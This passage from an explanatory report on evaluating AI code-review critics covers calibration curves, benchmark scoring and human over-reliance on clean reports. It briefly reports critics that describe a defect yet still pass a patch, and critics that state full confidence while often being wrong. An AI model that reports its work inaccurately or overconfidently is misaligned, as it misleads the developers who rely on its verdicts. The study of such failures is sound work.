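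Testers also need to look for mistakes in both kinds of label. The audit in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found faulty programs labelled correct and sound ones labelled buggy. Mahmud found six "buggy" hardware designs that worked correctly and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of all the bugs that the 12 critics appeared to miss. If testers recheck only the labels that the critic disagrees with, every correction favours the critic. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 patch labels and changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

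Running a critic several times on the same patch shows how much its report that nothing important remains depends on chance. When Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort, none of its verdicts changed, though with so few patches the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. A critic can also make the same mistake every time, so reviewing each of 100 patches five times still counts as a test on 100 patches, not 500.

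The last step is to follow up work that the critic passed in real use. Some faults will appear as bug reports, and a developer can trace each fix back to the change that introduced the bug. Automatic tracing is often wrong, however. Yang and colleagues traced 1,168 bugs by finding the change that had last touched the repaired lines, but an AI model judged that this change had introduced the bug in only 736 cases. Experts should also search a random sample of the passed work, because many faults never produce a bug report. If they find no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the false omission rate.

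The critic's instructions should be the same in the test as in normal use. Yang and colleagues didn't tell their reviewers that every change contained a bug, which was sensible because critics object more when the request implies there is a fault.

### Stated risks and calibration curves

A critic that states the probability that a problem remains makes a more precise claim than one that only passes or rejects, and it needs a different test. *Calibration* is how closely such probabilities match how often the problems turn out to exist. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) argues that the probability should be about the action someone will take, such as accepting a patch. A critic's confidence in its explanation is less useful to someone deciding whether to merge.

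Suppose a critic states the risk of an important problem for each of 400 changes, and a long follow-up then shows which changes had such a problem. The last two columns show what would happen if the critic gave a clean report to every change at or below the risk in that row.

| Stated risk | Changes | Later found faulty | Clean reports up to this risk | Share of them that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
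| 1% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 100 | 12 | 200 | 7% |
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 300 | 13% |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 400 | 22.5% |

A calibration curve plots the share of changes found faulty against the risk the critic stated. For a perfectly calibrated critic, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 5% is well above it, because 12 of those 100 changes were faulty. If the true risk were 5%, we would expect 12 or more faulty changes in only about one in 250 such tests, so the critic is almost certainly too optimistic. The true risk for changes like these is probably between 7% and 20%.

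The last two columns show the trade-off between giving more clean reports and getting fewer of them wrong. If the shop wants at most 5% of its clean reports to be wrong, the critic can give them only to the changes it rates at 1% risk, which are a quarter of all changes. Someone who believed the stated risks would also have included the changes rated at 5%, expecting 3% of the clean reports to be wrong, but 7% were.

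Good calibration is not enough to make a critic useful. A critic that stated a 22.5% risk for every one of these 400 changes would be perfectly calibrated on them, but nobody could use it to decide which ones to merge. Squared error, unlike a calibration curve, would penalize this.

This trade-off appears in Mahmud's study, where Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 116 hardware designs, four of which were buggy. Also requiring a pass from Gemini 3.1 Pro would reduce the total to 108, only one of which was buggy. The second requirement would therefore remove eight passes, including three of the four mistaken ones, which is worthwhile if someone can check the remaining designs by simulation.

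The critics' stated confidence in that study was less reliable. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs and was wrong on a fifth of them. Haiku's accuracy was about seven percentage points higher than its stated confidence. These figures combine passes and rejections. A critic could be well calibrated across both and still be too confident when it passes work, so clean reports need a separate calibration curve.

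### What benchmarks reward

Many benchmarks for AI reviewers can't give a reviewer credit for correctly reporting no problems. Every change in the collections from Pereira and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues has a known bug, so a reviewer that raises nothing can only lose marks. These benchmarks measure recall well, but a critic that never stops objecting may do best on them.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 pull requests that needed a substantive change and 500 that needed none. The pull requests in the two groups are similar in length, so a model can't use length to identify the clean ones. The benchmark also excludes changes with problems that reviewers missed and somebody fixed later. Any comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm. This is a strong design, but a critic that finds a real problem nobody has noticed yet will lose marks for it.

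The benchmark's headline measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true findings / (2 × true findings + false findings + missed problems).

F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving sound work alone. The 500 faulty pull requests contain about 950 problems. Suppose two critics each find 200 of these and also make 1,000 false findings. One makes all its false findings on faulty pull requests and correctly gives all 500 clean ones a clean report. The other makes two false findings on every clean pull request, so it clears none of them. Both have an F1 of 18.6%. The best system that Zeng and colleagues tested scored 19.4%, but that score doesn't show how often it correctly reported no problems.

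Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, give explicit credit for silence. For each of five programming languages, their benchmark has 450 faulty pull requests and 50 without bugs, for which the right answer is "No comment". The score is

0.9 × average share of listed problems covered + 0.1 × share of bug-free changes left alone.

A critic that comments on every change and covers 60% of the listed problems scores 54%, while one that covers 50% and stays silent on every bug-free change scores 55%. The reward for silence is small, so a critic that never gives a clean report can still score up to 90%.

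Kong and colleagues' benchmark of mathematical proofs treats valid and invalid work more equally. It scores a critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. This is low whenever either accuracy is low, so a critic that passes everything scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones, and it scores 54%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 67%. Mahmud's benchmark reports the two error rates separately, which is even more useful because a reader can put them into Bayes' rule. It also lets critics decline to judge, though its accuracy score counts that as a mistake.

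Recall against past human comments is a particularly bad way to test a critic's report that nothing important remains. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 human review threads, after removing those that were too short or that the author had rejected. When an AI model filtered out comments on matters such as style, naming and tests, only 865 threads about bugs remained. A critic told to raise only important problems should stay silent about most of the other 7,774, but a benchmark that scores it on matching human comments would count each silence as a miss. Missing a serious bug would not lower the critic's score if the human reviewers had missed it too.

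### Developers who trust a clean report too much

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on their own reviewer a serious risk. They warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is only one layer of defence.

This could leave a team worse off than having no critic. Of the 1,000 Django patches, 167 were wrong. If human reviewers working alone caught 60% of the wrong ones, they would let 67 through. If people and Opus at high effort both reviewed every patch, and their mistakes were independent, only 30 would get through. But if people stopped reading the patches that Opus passed, 76 would get through, more than with no critic. The 60% is invented, but the team would also end up worse off with any human reviewers who catch more than 55% of the wrong patches.

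People and AI critics may also look for different things, which makes it riskier to replace one with the other. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, the three AI reviewers raised none of the human reviewers' concerns on 347 of 446 pull requests that changed coding agents' instructions. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments on instruction files but 2.8% of the human reviewers' comments. People were much more likely to point out that something was missing, so a report of no problems from these AI reviewers would be poor evidence that the instructions were complete.

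A company can measure over-reliance by showing the critic's clean reports to human reviewers for a random half of the changes, hiding them for the rest, and comparing how many important problems the reviewers find. If they find fewer when they can see the clean report, the company should subtract that loss from the benefit of using the critic.

### What a clean report should state

A bare "No further issues" encourages readers to rely on it too much because it gives them no reason to doubt it. A better report on the online shop's refund code would include four claims that someone can check.

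| Part of the report | Example for the refund code | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Read the whole refund module, but not the payment library | The log of files that the critic opened |
| Checks run | Ran the existing tests, but did not simulate slow replies from the bank | The log of commands |
| Threshold | Raised only faults that could lose money or expose data, and held back four nitpicks | The list of findings held back |
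| Remaining risk | A 12% chance of an important problem | Follow-up of earlier reports with the same score |

If the critic estimates a 5% risk that a change is faulty, but 12 of the last 100 changes with that estimate turned out to be faulty, the software that produces the report should show 12% and the number of past cases behind that figure. This record applies only to the same critic doing the same kind of work. The team needs to test again after a new model, a new prompt or a move from marketing pages to payment code.

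The list of findings the critic held back may be the most valuable part for a cautious reader, because the critics in Shen and colleagues' experiment often described a defect and still passed the patch. If a critic notices that a slow reply from the bank might trigger a second refund but doubts that it matters, it can still give its verdict and list the concern below. The shop's developer, who knows how often the bank is slow, can then decide whether to fix the problem.
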